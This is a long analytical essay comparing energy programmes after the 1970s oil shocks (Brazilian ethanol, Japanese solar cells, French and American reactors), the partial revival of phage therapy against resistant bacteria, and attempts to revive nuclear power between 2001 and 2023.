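Brazil imported about 80% of its oil. *Proálcool, 50 anos de história*, by Tonelli, Melo and colleagues, puts the import bill at $1.4 billion for 1971–73 and $8.6 billion for the next three years. Sugar prices also collapsed, from 65 cents a pound in November 1974 to 13 cents in June 1975, just after many mills had borrowed to expand. In November 1975 the military government launched Proálcool, a national programme to turn sugar cane into ethanol for motor fuel. Brazil had required importers to add ethanol to petrol as early as 1931.

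Ordinary engines can run on petrol with about 20% ethanol if the ethanol contains almost no water, and the first phase of Proálcool relied on this. The government gave distilleries cheap loans, bought their ethanol and set a target of 20% ethanol in the national fuel supply. Production rose from about half a billion litres a year to more than 3 billion by 1980.

After the second oil shock, the government went further and persuaded carmakers to sell cars that ran on ethanol alone, which could use a cheaper grade containing some water. Early models corroded and would not start on cool mornings, so the government offered tax cuts and promised that a litre of ethanol would cost no more than 59% of the price of a litre of petrol. Investors and the government put $5.4 billion into the programme between 1980 and 1985. Production reached 12.3 billion litres a year, above the target of 10.7 billion.

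Brazil's ethanol programme was more vulnerable to cheap oil than France's reactors were. A distillery needs new cane every year, so much of its cost recurs, and a mill can turn the same cane into sugar instead. When oil prices fell in 1986, the government protected drivers by raising the tax on petrol, which kept demand for ethanol growing. But it was short of money and held down the price it paid producers (The Truth About Cars, *Dispatches Do Brasil*, 2015). Meanwhile, sugar prices were recovering and droughts reduced the harvest. In 1989 and 1990 filling stations ran short of ethanol, and owners of ethanol-only cars could not use petrol instead.

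Buyers went back to petrol cars. President Fernando Collor threatened to end the programme in 1990, but the Gulf crisis raised oil prices again that year, and he kept the rule that ethanol be blended into petrol. This gave the mills a market that did not depend on ethanol-only cars. Production still shrank by 4.5% a year between 1996 and 2002, while the state withdrew its price controls.

In 2003 Volkswagen introduced a car that could run on petrol, ethanol or any mixture of the two. Such flex-fuel cars made up 3.5% of new car registrations that year and 82% in 2006. Use of pure ethanol as a fuel rose fivefold between 2003 and 2009. Rising oil prices contributed to this second revival, but so did the new engine, because drivers who had feared being stranded by another ethanol shortage could now use petrol instead.

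### Japanese solar cells

Japan's Sunshine Project began in 1974, but officials had started planning it before the embargo. Its researchers worked on seven kinds of energy, including hydrogen, ocean heat and liquid fuel from coal. The project aimed to cut the cost of solar cells to a hundredth by 2000. Kuwano concedes in *Japan's World-Leading Renewable Energy Development* that solar power could not compete with ordinary electricity in the late 1970s. He has a stake in solar power's reputation, because he later ran Sanyo, one of the companies that made the cells, but this admission hardly helps his side.

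Sanyo and Sharp decided to put solar cells in electronics instead. One cell gives only about half a volt, so Sanyo found a way to lay many cells of thin silicon film on a single sheet of glass and join them in series. In 1980 it began selling them for pocket calculators. A calculator uses little power, and its owner will pay a high price per unit of electricity to avoid changing batteries.

Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, credits demand for solar cells in calculators, watches, toys, telephone relay stations and remote homes with keeping the solar industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, when energy was cheap and governments had lost interest. Most of this demand did not depend on the price of oil.

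Solar cells reached ordinary roofs in the 1990s. In 1992 the power companies agreed to buy households' surplus electricity, and in 1994 the government began paying half the cost of a rooftop system. It announced that the subsidy would fall to zero over ten years, so manufacturers could plan ahead and justify larger factories. More than 200,000 households had installed panels by 2005, and installation costs fell by over 65% in a decade, according to MacroPolo.

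The subsidy only partly explains why households bought solar panels. Shin points out in *Preparing a Solar Take-Off* that only one applicant in five or six received it, and that solar electricity in 2003 still cost nearly twice as much as power from the grid. Many households must have wanted panels for reasons other than saving money.

Nemet attributes nearly all of the fall in the cost of solar panels over three decades to factories a hundred times larger, a doubling of efficiency and cheaper silicon. Japan was responsible for only part of this. Most of the twenty most important technical improvements were made between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, mostly in the United States, which then cut its research. Japan kept demand growing until German subsidies after 2000 and Chinese factories brought larger falls in cost.

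### Who paid while oil was cheap

| Programme | Built by 1986 | Second reason | Cost as output grew | Who would have lost from closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French reactors | Most of the eventual 58 | National industry, independence | Rose | EDF, the state behind its debts, electricity users |
| Danish wind | Little at home, but large exports | Exports, avoiding nuclear power, later climate | Fell | Turbine makers, cooperative members |
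| Brazilian ethanol | Distilleries for over 10 billion litres a year, millions of cars | Sugar mills, trade balance, later climate | Fell, but stayed above cheap petrol | Mills, cane growers, drivers |
| Japanese solar cells | Calculator-cell factories, very few roofs | Electronics, exports, later climate | Fell | Electronics firms, researchers |

The French programme was protected by the many plants it had finished before oil prices fell, whereas Denmark and Japan had built little at home by then. Falling costs helped Danish wind and Japanese solar, while French reactors survived despite rising costs. All four programmes had a second reason to continue, but that explains less than it seems to, because supporters can find one for almost any programme. Supporters of America's synthetic fuel plants, for example, also promised jobs and security.

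It matters more whether the second reason brought in money. In each of the four countries, someone kept paying while oil was cheap, and those payments did not depend on the world oil price. EDF and the Danish utilities could charge customers who had no other supplier. Brazilian motorists bought ethanol with every tank of blended petrol, and Japanese firms had customers for calculators.

### Reactors that American utilities cancelled

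American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, including every one ordered after 1973. They faced the same oil shocks as EDF and used similar technology, so the American case is a useful test.

Most of the reactor cancellations came while oil was still expensive. Oil produced only about 17% of American electricity in 1973, so a higher oil price did little to make reactors more attractive. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to about 2%, and high interest rates made slow construction very costly. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, regulators also required changes to plants already under construction.

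France had the same slump in demand but built reactors faster. Grubler gives a mean construction time of 76 months for French reactors and 108 for a large American sample. At the 65-month average of the CP1 series, a French reactor begun in January 1975 would have been running by mid-1980, when oil prices were close to their peak. At the American average, it would have started running in 1984.

American utilities also had captive customers, but they could not be sure of recovering the cost of a reactor from them. State regulators could forbid a utility to charge customers for a reactor the regulators thought unnecessary or badly managed, and in the 1980s they often did. EDF faced no such regulator, so the American experience is consistent with the explanation that a reliable payer saved the French programme.

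Owners abandoned some unfinished reactors despite having spent heavily on them. The owners of the Zimmer reactor in Ohio had described it as 97% complete, but they gave it up in 1984 because correcting faulty work would have cost over $1 billion more. They converted the plant to burn coal. In 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it had abandoned. Most of the reactors that American utilities finished kept running, and in 1990 they supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity.

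### The limits of four survivors

These four programmes are in the comparison because they survived. Finding out what makes survival likely would require a list of every energy programme that governments started after 1973, including those that closed quietly. The selection matters even within Japan's project, where solar cells became an industry but coal liquefaction and ocean thermal power, which had the same sponsor and began in the same year, never succeeded commercially.

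Several explanations also fit the four survivors and one failure equally well. France had a reliable payer, fast construction, a powerful state and courts that gave opponents little recourse, and five cases are too few to separate their effects. The idea that a reliable payer matters most came from these cases, so they cannot confirm it.

A programme's survival does not show that it was worth its cost. EDF built more reactors than France needed, and Danish electricity customers paid extra for wind power for decades. Some of the later success was also luck. Proálcool's planners could not have counted on the flex-fuel engine in 1975, and Nemet warns that many technologies have no early market, as solar cells had in pocket calculators, to support them until they become cheap.

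## 1990s to 2026: antibiotic resistance and the partial return of phage therapy

The need for an alternative to antibiotics has grown slowly for decades because bacteria keep becoming resistant to them, whereas the need for oil substitutes rose suddenly in the 1970s and had mostly gone by 1986. Antibiotic resistance has revived interest in bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells. Western doctors, who had largely abandoned phages by the 1950s, now use them again, mostly on patients whom antibiotics have failed to cure. However, the American drug regulator, the FDA, has not yet licensed a phage as a medicine.

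### How a phage kills a bacterium

A typical phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail with fibres at the end. The fibres attach to one particular molecule on a bacterium's surface, the receptor, and the phage injects its DNA. The bacterium may destroy this DNA, for example with enzymes that cut it up. If it doesn't, its machinery copies the DNA and makes phage proteins, which assemble into dozens or hundreds of new phages. Phage enzymes then break open the cell wall, and the new phages spread to nearby bacteria, so a small dose can multiply at the site of an infection.

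Phages that always kill in this way are called lytic. Doctors avoid temperate phages, which insert their DNA into the bacterium's genome instead. Temperate phages may carry genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, according to *Phage Therapy Advances Into Phase 3 Trials as Access Barriers Persist* (Parkinson, 2026).

Most phages work on only some strains of one species, because their tail fibres must fit a receptor on the bacterium and their DNA must survive that strain's defences. This spares most of the harmless bacteria in the body. But a laboratory usually has to grow the patient's bacteria and test phages on them before treatment, whereas a doctor can prescribe a broad antibiotic before knowing which bacterium is responsible.

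Bacteria also become resistant to phages. A few may have a mutation that changes or removes the receptor the phage attaches to, and these survive and multiply. Pirnay, Djebara and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized bacteriophage therapy outcomes for 100 consecutive cases*, found resistance in 7 of the 16 patients they could test. In five, the bacteria had mutated, and in the other two, a strain that the phages could not infect had taken over.

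Bacteria that become resistant to a phage can become more vulnerable to antibiotics. One phage probably attaches to a pump that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections, uses to expel antibiotics. In one patient, the bacteria became resistant to this phage through a mutation in the pump, and the dose of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin needed to stop them fell to an eighth or less of its previous level.

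Laboratories can also adapt a phage by growing it repeatedly on the patient's bacteria and keeping the variants that kill best. This may further narrow the range of strains the phage can kill. Before the Belgian team adapted one phage, it had moderate activity against 3 of 16 strains. Afterwards, it worked well enough only against the patient's own strain.

### Before and after antibiotics

Frederick Twort discovered phages in 1915, and Félix d'Hérelle described their use as a treatment in 1917. Drug companies were selling them by the 1930s. Many of these products contained debris from the bacteria used to grow the phages, and some contained no live phages. A 1934 review for the American Medical Association found contradictory evidence on whether they worked. The main objections to phages therefore predated antibiotics: the trials were weak, the products were impure, and each phage killed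 only a narrow range of bacteria.

Phage therapy declined in the West without being banned. *Efficacy and tolerability of a cocktail of bacteriophages to treat burn wounds*, by Jault, Leclerc and colleagues, attributes the decline to antibiotics being so easy to use. In terms of the inequality, antibiotics reduced *B*, the benefit of phages, to almost nothing, so there was little reason to work on the objections.

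Doctors in Georgia, Poland and Russia kept using phages routinely. The institute that the Georgian microbiologist George Eliava founded in Tbilisi in 1923 still makes them. Jault and colleagues knew of no studies from the three countries that met modern standards, though they noted that any such studies might be available only in Russian. But when Belgian doctors began treating patients with phages, they based their doses on the Eliava Institute's advice and on old Soviet instructions.

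Antibiotic resistance was only one cause of the revival. The end of the Soviet Union made it much easier for Western researchers to visit Tbilisi, and cheap genome sequencing later made it practical to check a phage for dangerous genes.

### A need that grows over decades

Resistant infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019, according to an estimate that Pirnay and colleagues cite. Researchers at the Global Burden of Disease project later revised the estimates to 1.06 million deaths in 1990 and 1.14 million in 2021, and forecast 1.91 million for 2050. The total grew slowly between 1990 and 2021 because deaths among young children fell by more than half while deaths among old people rose steeply. A much larger figure, 10 million a year by 2050, appears in many appeals for funding, including the final report of a European phage project on CORDIS, the European Union's research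 database.

The lower forecast implies growth of about 1.8% a year. At that rate, the need for a treatment that takes 15 years to develop would grow by about 30% before the treatment was ready. However, slow growth rarely produces an event that opens a policy window, and phages have received far less money than Congress promised for synthetic fuels.

Few new antibiotics are coming that could remove the need for phage therapy. The World Health Organization counted 90 antibacterial agents in clinical trials in 2025, down from 97 two years earlier, and considered only 15 of the 90 innovative.

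Much of the revival of phage therapy has come from patients with otherwise untreatable infections. These patients need it urgently, and the need lasts a few weeks at most.

### Two trials that disappointed

PhagoBurn, an EU-funded trial that Jault and colleagues published in 2019, was the first large test of phages by modern standards. It compared a mixture of 12 phages with a standard silver cream for burns infected with *P. aeruginosa*. The researchers planned for 125 patients but recruited 27 and could analyse 25. The phages took a median of 144 hours to reduce the bacteria by the set amount, while the cream took 47. The trial ended early, in January 2017, because the phages were not working well enough.

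The phages in PhagoBurn had decayed after manufacture, which is good evidence that they are hard to store. Patients should have received a million per millilitre, but *Phage Therapy in the 21st Century* puts the real dose at between 10 and 100, at least 10,000 times too weak. The median age was 61 in the phage group and 37 in the other, and *Towards Inhaled Phage Therapy in Western Europe* adds that the phage patients had more bacteria at the start, though smaller burns. Production of the 12-phage mixture took twice as long as planned, which left less time to find patients. PhagoBurn is therefore weak evidence against phages at a proper dose.

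A trial in Tbilisi, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021, was larger and included a placebo group. Swiss and Georgian researchers randomly assigned 113 men who had urinary infections and were due for prostate surgery to one of three seven-day treatments. Thirty-seven received Pyophage, a phage mixture sold in Georgia, directly into the bladder, 38 received a placebo solution the same way, and 38 took antibiotics. CIDRAP's *Stewardship / Resistance Scan for Sep 17, 2020* (2020), a bulletin from the University of Minnesota, reports that the phages were no worse than the antibiotics by the trial's standard, but no better than the placebo.

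The phages did as well as the antibiotics, but that means little if the antibiotics hardly worked. According to the NHS's *Intravesical bacteriophages for treating urinary tract infections*, even the most successful of the three treatments gave a normal urine culture in only 35% of the men. Washing out the bladder may itself remove bacteria, which would make any benefit from the phages harder to see. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

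Many phage researchers blame such results on giving every patient the same mixture. They may be right, but the reduced dose that PhagoBurn's patients received explains that trial's failure at least as well.

### Phages chosen for one patient

The treatment of Tom Patterson, a psychiatrist from San Diego, revived American interest in phage therapy. In 2015 he fell ill on holiday in Egypt with an abdominal infection caused by *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium often resistant to many drugs. *Phage Therapy Enhanced by Using Engineered Bacteriophages* describes how he got worse for more than four months, until several organs were failing. His wife, the epidemiologist Steffanie Strathdee, helped find researchers who had phages and obtain the FDA's permission to use them. Laboratories at the US Navy and Texas A&M University identified nine phages that killed his strain. Doctors gave them to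 him in 2016, into a vein and through the skin, and he recovered. Strathdee now co-directs a phage centre at the University of California, San Diego.

One patient's recovery cannot prove that the phages were responsible. *The Therapeutic Potential of Phages in Multi-Drug Resistance Infections and Future Directions* gives the usual reasons for caution: patients receive other treatments at the same time, and doctors are more likely to publish successes.

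The Belgian-led series avoids the second problem because it includes patients whatever their result. Pirnay and colleagues reported on the first 100 consecutive patients for whom their consortium arranged treatment, between 2008 and 2022. Antibiotics had already failed in most of them. The patients' doctors reported improvement in 77% of 114 infections, and the targeted bacteria disappeared in 61% of the 106 with adequate tests. For comparison, *Phage therapy for multidrug-resistant pulmonary infections* cites a review of 23 published case studies in which 87.5% of patients improved or cleared the infection. Publication bias would produce a gap in that direction, although the infections were not the same.

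The series still had no control group. The treating doctors knew that their patients had received phages, and they judged the improvement themselves. In 69% of infections the patients also took antibiotics, and the odds of eliminating the bacteria were 70% lower without them. This may be because the two treatments help each other, and the team found signs of this in the laboratory for 9 of 10 patients tested. It may also be because the antibiotics, rather than the phages, killed many of the bacteria.

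The 100 patients were also unusual because a suitable phage existed for them. The military hospital in Brussels that ran the programme received 1,066 requests over the period. Of the 260 requests the team examined closely, 124 had failed because the hospital had no phage for the species of bacterium, and another five because its phages did not kill the patient's strain.

### The Staphylococcus aureus trial

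The best controlled evidence so far concerns *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, a common infection that often kills. *Bacteriophage therapy for drug-resistant Staphylococcus aureus infections* reports that an earlier Australian study gave phages to 13 such patients, of whom seven improved and six died. Because the study had no control group, nobody could tell whether the patients did better or worse than they would have without phages.

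Armata Pharmaceuticals, a Californian company, then ran a randomised trial of a fixed phage mixture, AP-SA02. *A Phase 2a Randomized, Double-Blind, Controlled Trial of the Efficacy and Safety* (Miller, Kolar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 patients were assigned to receive the mixture through a vein every six hours for five days, and 13 to receive a placebo. All also received the best available antibiotics. On day 12, hospital doctors who did not know which patients had received phages judged that 21 of 24 phage patients (88%) and 7 of 12 placebo patients (58%) had responded. Four weeks after the antibiotics ended, none of the phage patients had relapsed or failed to respond, compared with about a quarter of the placebo group.

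The result is encouraging but fragile. The published *p*-value for day 12 is 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. It matches a chi-squared test, which is unreliable in groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which is more suitable, gives 0.09 for the same data. An independent committee counted one fewer response in the phage group, and with its figures even the chi-squared test gives 0.10. The day-12 count also leaves out five phage patients and one placebo patient. If all six had failed to respond, the response rates would be 72% with phages and 54% with placebo.

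The difference in relapses is stronger evidence, since both sets of assessors found it and its *p*-value was below 0.025, but it depends on about three patients in the placebo group.

Armata Pharmaceuticals (2026) plans a larger trial to test whether adding AP-SA02 to antibiotics improves the response at the end of antibiotic treatment and 28 days later. The FDA gave the product Breakthrough Therapy status in September, according to BioPharmCatalyst's *Definium DFTX Phase 3 GAD Success; Armata ARMP FDA Breakthrough* (2026). Armata had expected to start the trial in the second half of 2026, but in October Corbit's *Armata Strengthens Phage Therapy Patents Ahead of Planned Phase 3 Trial* (2026) still described it as planned. Strathdee told Parkinson that another company, Locus Biosciences, already has an engineered phage in a Phase 3 trial against recurrent urinary infections in women.

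### Rules written for a fixed product

A regulator normally approves one product with a fixed composition, based on trials of that product. In PhagoBurn, each of the 12 phages counted as a drug and the mixture as a drug product. This suits a company like Armata, which wants to sell the same mixture to everyone, but not a hospital that picks phages for each patient and replaces them when the bacteria change. The Belgian programme used 43 batches of 26 phages for its 100 patients, and Pirnay and colleagues say that full licensing and manufacturing rules would have made this impossible.

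Doctors have worked around the problem with exemptions for particular patients. In the United States, the FDA grants compassionate use one patient at a time, whereas an emergency authorisation can make a product available to millions of people. Strathdee's centre has never had a compassionate-use request refused.

According to *Bacteriophages for Chronic Wound Treatment*, from 2007 the military hospital in Brussels relied on the Declaration of Helsinki to use phages. A clause in this code of research ethics for doctors allows unproven treatments when proven ones have failed. Around 2018 the Belgian authorities began to treat phages as ingredients for magistral preparations, medicines that a pharmacist makes up on a doctor's prescription for a named patient. The hospital grows a stock of each phage, and the national health institute, Sciensano, sequences the phage's genome and tests the stock's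 strength and purity. A pharmacist can then combine approved stocks without a new licence for each mixture. If the right phage is in stock, treatment can begin at once. Otherwise, producing and testing one takes about three weeks on average, which is too long for many patients.

Guidance elsewhere has been more cautious. In 2025 the British medicines regulator explained how its existing rules apply to phages, including the route for unlicensed medicines made for individual patients. The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, added a chapter on phages that came into force the same year. Both clarify what manufacturers have to test, but a company generally still needs clinical trials to sell a phage product.

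Practical difficulties are a greater barrier to phage therapy than regulation. Strathdee does not consider the FDA the main obstacle, and the Belgian figures support her view. In the sample it analysed, the Brussels hospital turned down 245 requests, none of them for lack of legal permission. Laboratories still send bacteria to one another by post while the patient gets sicker, and some of Strathdee's cases have needed five or six laboratories to find, produce and test the phages.

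### Who would pay

A company usually recovers the cost of trials by selling a patented drug. Patents on natural phages are weak or unavailable because many countries don't let a company patent an organism merely for having isolated it. A company can patent an engineered phage, a particular mixture of phages or a method of treatment, and Corbit reports that Armata has obtained two US patents on treatment methods. But Jault and colleagues cite an estimate of 10³² phages in nature, so a competitor can look for different phages that kill the same bacterium.

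Sales are a problem even with a good patent, because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance and patients take them for days rather than years. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the next year. A phage mixture made for one patient has only one possible customer, and the Belgian hospital gave its phages away.

Armata may avoid part of this problem because it is not relying on antibiotic resistance to create demand. More than half of the patients in its trial had strains that ordinary antibiotics can still kill. If adding phages prevents relapses in these patients too, the market will be much larger, and the product will be worth buying even if someone invents a better antibiotic.

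Armata Pharmaceuticals depends on backers for now. In March 2026 it disclosed that its auditor had raised doubts about whether it could stay in business. In May it announced a $25 million loan from its largest shareholder, and in September another $3.7 million from the American military, which has long been interested in infected wounds. Public money pays for much of the remaining research. The US government recently funded three phage centres, and Strathdee expects the European Union to announce three grants for trials across several countries.

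### Which objections have been answered

Of the objections to phage therapy, purity is the closest to being resolved. Manufacturers can now remove most bacterial toxins and sequence each phage to check for dangerous genes, and PhagoBurn's producers met the same manufacturing standard as other drugs. In the Belgian series, doctors suspected that phages caused seven reactions, none of them serious. PhagoBurn's producers did not solve the separate problem of keeping a mixture at full strength in storage.

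Phages still have a narrow range, though this matters less for some infections than for others. Armata's results suggest that one mixture can cover enough strains of *S. aureus*. For many other bacteria, a laboratory must still search for a matching phage, and for some species it finds mostly temperate phages. AI may shorten the search. Bender (2026), in *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection*, reports that the start-up Radical Numerics used a model trained on records of which phages infect which bacteria. In a test on 37 strains of *E. coli* new to the model, its top two suggestions included a working phage for 91% of the eligible strains. The company also used the model to design a phage for a patient whose *E. coli* had resisted both antibiotics and the available phages. It has not disclosed the patient's outcome.

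The need for treatments has mostly outweighed the objection that trials of phage therapy are weak. A doctor whose patient is dying of an infection that no antibiotic can treat may reasonably try phages based on case reports, since the known risks are small and the alternative is probably death. The same evidence would not justify giving phages to a patient whose infection an antibiotic can treat.

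Success for Armata's fixed mixture would not show that phages chosen for each patient work, either. Researchers can test that by randomly assigning patients to a personalised phage or a placebo. *Current Clinical Landscape and Global Potential of Bacteriophage Therapy* lists one such trial, in patients with diabetes whose foot bones are infected with *S. aureus*.

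## 2001 to 2023: climate goals and the first attempts to revive nuclear power

Climate change, like antibiotic resistance, creates a need that grows over decades. Nuclear reactors emit no carbon dioxide while running and can run day and night, so governments that wanted to cut emissions became interested in them again. Between 2001 and 2023 they tried twice to revive nuclear power. The first attempt, in the United States, led to licence applications for 28 reactors, and utilities finished two of them. The second followed the Paris climate agreement of 2015 and mostly kept old reactors open.

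### Why rich countries had stopped building

Construction began on 288 reactors between 1971 and 1980 but on only 30 between 1991 and 2000, with no starts in 1995, according to *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2024), a yearbook from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

High costs and slow growth in demand, which had led American utilities to cancel so many reactors, were a large part of the reason. A utility that did need a new power station could build a gas plant in two or three years for far less money. Several countries had also opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities there lost the captive customers who had paid for earlier reactors.

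Accidents strengthened opposition to nuclear power. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. Italy held a referendum the next year and then closed its reactors. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* argues that the public overestimates the danger, but accepts that accidents reduced governments' commitment. Also, no country had opened a permanent store for spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

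### What climate policy added

A coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and an efficient gas plant about 0.37 tonnes. A carbon price of $30 a tonne therefore adds about $30 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and $11 to the cost of gas power, but nothing to the cost of nuclear power. The carbon price raises *B*, the benefit of nuclear power, but doesn't change the objections to it.

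Wind and solar power gain the same advantage, but reactors are also "firm", meaning that grid operators can count on them at any hour and in any season. Firm low-carbon power is worth little extra until a country wants to close the gas plants that fill in when the wind drops, so in 2005 most of this value was still decades away.

### The American "nuclear renaissance"

In 2002 President George W. Bush announced a programme to have a new reactor running by 2010. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added loan guarantees and a tax credit of 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to the Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance*, supporters said the new designs would cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt before financing and take no more than 48 months to build. According to Power Magazine (2008), the country could have about 30 new reactors within two decades.

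The Congressional Research Service's *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina* (2017) counts 28 reactors in the applications filed from 2007 to 2009. By August 2017 the applicants had withdrawn or suspended 14 of these, and the regulator had approved 12. Utilities started building only four, two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Both states set electricity prices to cover a utility's approved costs and let the utilities charge customers for the reactors years before they produced any power. Nobody started building a reactor in a state where power plants had to compete. This fits the pattern of the 1980s, when programmes with a reliable payer survived.

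Vogtle's owners expected to spend $14 billion and to open the two reactors in 2016 and 2017, according to EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* puts the owners' cost at $31 billion. Adding the $3.7 billion that Westinghouse, the original contractor, paid to leave the project brings the total to nearly $35 billion, or more than $15,000 per kilowatt. Financing and two decades of inflation account for only part of the difference from the original promise.

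In 2008, V.C. Summer's owners expected to pay $9.8 billion for two new reactors and to finish them in 2016 and 2019. Westinghouse had agreed to fixed prices that turned out far too low, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Bankruptcy let it reject the contracts, which left the owners to pay most of the overrun. They had already spent about $9 billion, and their new estimate was $17.9 billion, excluding much of the interest. They now expected to finish in 2022 and 2025, too late for the tax credit under the law at the time. They abandoned the project on 31 July 2017, and about 5,100 construction workers lost their jobs.

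The owners would have had to spend roughly another $9 billion, plus interest, for 2,200 megawatts. With gas so cheap, that was hard to justify whatever they had already spent. (Interest in finishing the reactors revived when data centres began to need power.)

### Why it failed

Shale gas did much to stall the nuclear revival. New drilling methods released so much gas that the benchmark American price fell from an average of about $8.90 per million British thermal units in 2008 to about $2.50 in 2016. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million units per megawatt-hour, so its fuel cost per megawatt-hour fell from $62 to $18. A reactor's owner would have needed a carbon price of about $120 a tonne to offset that drop. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have priced carbon, probably well below $120 a tonne in its first decade, but the Senate never voted on it.

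Utilities also had little need for large new plants of any kind, because American electricity use hardly grew in the decade to 2017.

Neither cause explains why the reactors that utilities did start cost so much. Europe had no shale boom, yet its first reactor of a new French design, in Finland, took 18 years to reach regular operation, and the second, at Flamanville in France, took 17 years to connect to the grid. EDF had built the reactors in its most numerous earlier series in an average of 65 months. By the 2000s, many of its experienced engineers had retired and suppliers had left the business. Lost skills cannot be the whole explanation, because China had plenty of recent experience and still took nine years to build its first Westinghouse reactor of the Vogtle type, compared with ten years at Vogtle. The new designs were also harder to build, partly because they had to contain a melted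 core and withstand an aircraft crash.

Britain planned 11 reactors, with 16 gigawatts of capacity due by 2030. Developers have started building only two of them, at Hinkley Point. When EDF committed to these in 2016, it expected to pay £18 billion in 2015 prices and finish in 2025. By January 2024, its estimate had reached £35 billion in the same prices, and completion could come as late as 2032.

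### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. The three running reactors shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, initially about 6% of the reactor's full output, and pumps have to carry that heat away. Diesel generators ran the pumps for less than an hour before a tsunami flooded them. The fuel in all three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, and the strain of evacuation contributed to more than 2,000 deaths.

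Fukushima strengthened the objection about safety, *W*, far beyond Japan. Japan closed all its reactors for inspection and then required them to meet new safety rules. Nuclear power's share of Japan's electricity fell from 29% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2015. Germany closed eight reactors within months and returned to an earlier plan to close the rest. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Capacity Trend* shows world capacity falling from 370.9 gigawatts to 350.7 in 2011.

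The American projects were already faltering about two years before the 2011 Fukushima accident, so the accident cannot have been the main cause of their failure. Entergy suspended its application for a reactor at Grand Gulf in Mississippi in January 2009, and AmerenUE stopped work on one in Missouri in April. That June, *Renaissance Watch* (2009), in the trade magazine Nuclear News, described an "air of doubt" around the new projects. The accident did help to end a project in Texas in which the owner of the Fukushima plant had planned to invest. It had more effect in Britain, where the accident and competition in the electricity market made new reactors hard for utilities to justify to their shareholders.

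### Keeping old reactors open

In the Paris Agreement, nearly every country promised to help keep global warming well below 2°C. The agreement does not mention nuclear power and lets each country choose its methods. In the United States, the most urgent choice was what to do about operating reactors that were losing money because of cheap gas. Owners closed 13 of them between 2013 and 2022, and gas plants often replaced much of their output.

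New York and Illinois agreed in 2016 to pay the owners of reactors at risk of closing about $17 per megawatt-hour for avoiding emissions. New York based its payment on a federal estimate of the damage that carbon dioxide does. Yet within months the state's governor arranged to close Indian Point, a plant about 40 kilometres from New York City, because he thought it was unsafe. Its electricity was as clean as that of the upstate reactors he was subsidising, but many more people lived near it.

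California's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, had a similar reprieve. Its owner agreed in 2016 to close it when its licences expired in 2024 and 2025. In August 2020 a heatwave forced the state to cut off power to hundreds of thousands of homes. Two years later, the legislature allowed the plant to run until 2030 and offered a $1.4 billion loan. Climate goals made it hard for California to replace the plant with gas, but the immediate reason for keeping it open was the risk of more blackouts.

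The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 extended support to the whole American reactor fleet. For most reactors, the tax credit is worth up to $15 per megawatt-hour until 2032. It shrinks by 80 cents for each dollar a plant earns above $25 per megawatt-hour, and disappears at $43.75. A plant that sells its power at $30 gets $11. Like the price guarantees for synthetic fuel, the credit costs the government most when energy is cheap, but it supports plants that already exist. The act also offered generous credits for new reactors, but no others were under construction in the country when Vogtle's second new unit opened in 2024.

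### Is nuclear power "sustainable"?

The European Union's taxonomy is a list of activities that investment funds may describe as environmentally sustainable. To qualify, an activity must help with one environmental goal and do no significant harm to the others. Nuclear power helps to limit emissions, so the dispute over including it was about waste.

In 2020 the European Commission's expert group declined to recommend nuclear power for the EU's list of sustainable investments, because it could not show that the waste would do no significant harm over the long periods it stays dangerous. The Commission's own research centre concluded the next year that nuclear power did no more harm than technologies already on the list. France and several eastern members wanted it included, while Germany, Austria and Luxembourg objected. On 31 December 2021, eight weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the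 Commission circulated a compromise that included both nuclear power and some gas plants, on conditions. For a new reactor to qualify, its country needs, among other things, a detailed plan to have a disposal site for its most dangerous waste working by 2050.

In July 2022 the European Parliament voted 328 to 278 against blocking the rule. Austria sued, and an EU court dismissed the case in 2025. The label may make borrowing a little cheaper, but it provides no funding.

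### The pledge to triple capacity

In December 2023, at the UN climate conference in Dubai, 22 countries signed a declaration to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *22 countries commit at COP28 to tripling nuclear capacity by 2050* (2023). For the first time in the UN climate process, the conference's main text also named nuclear power among the technologies that countries should speed up, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global energy developments* (2026).

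The declaration's baseline for the tripling is 2020, when the IAEA counted 369.8 gigawatts of capacity, so the target is about 1,110 gigawatts. Reaching it from the end of 2023 would require a net gain of about 27 gigawatts a year. New reactors added 31 gigawatts in each of the two best years on record, 1984 and 1985. In 2023 they added 5 gigawatts, while closures removed 6.

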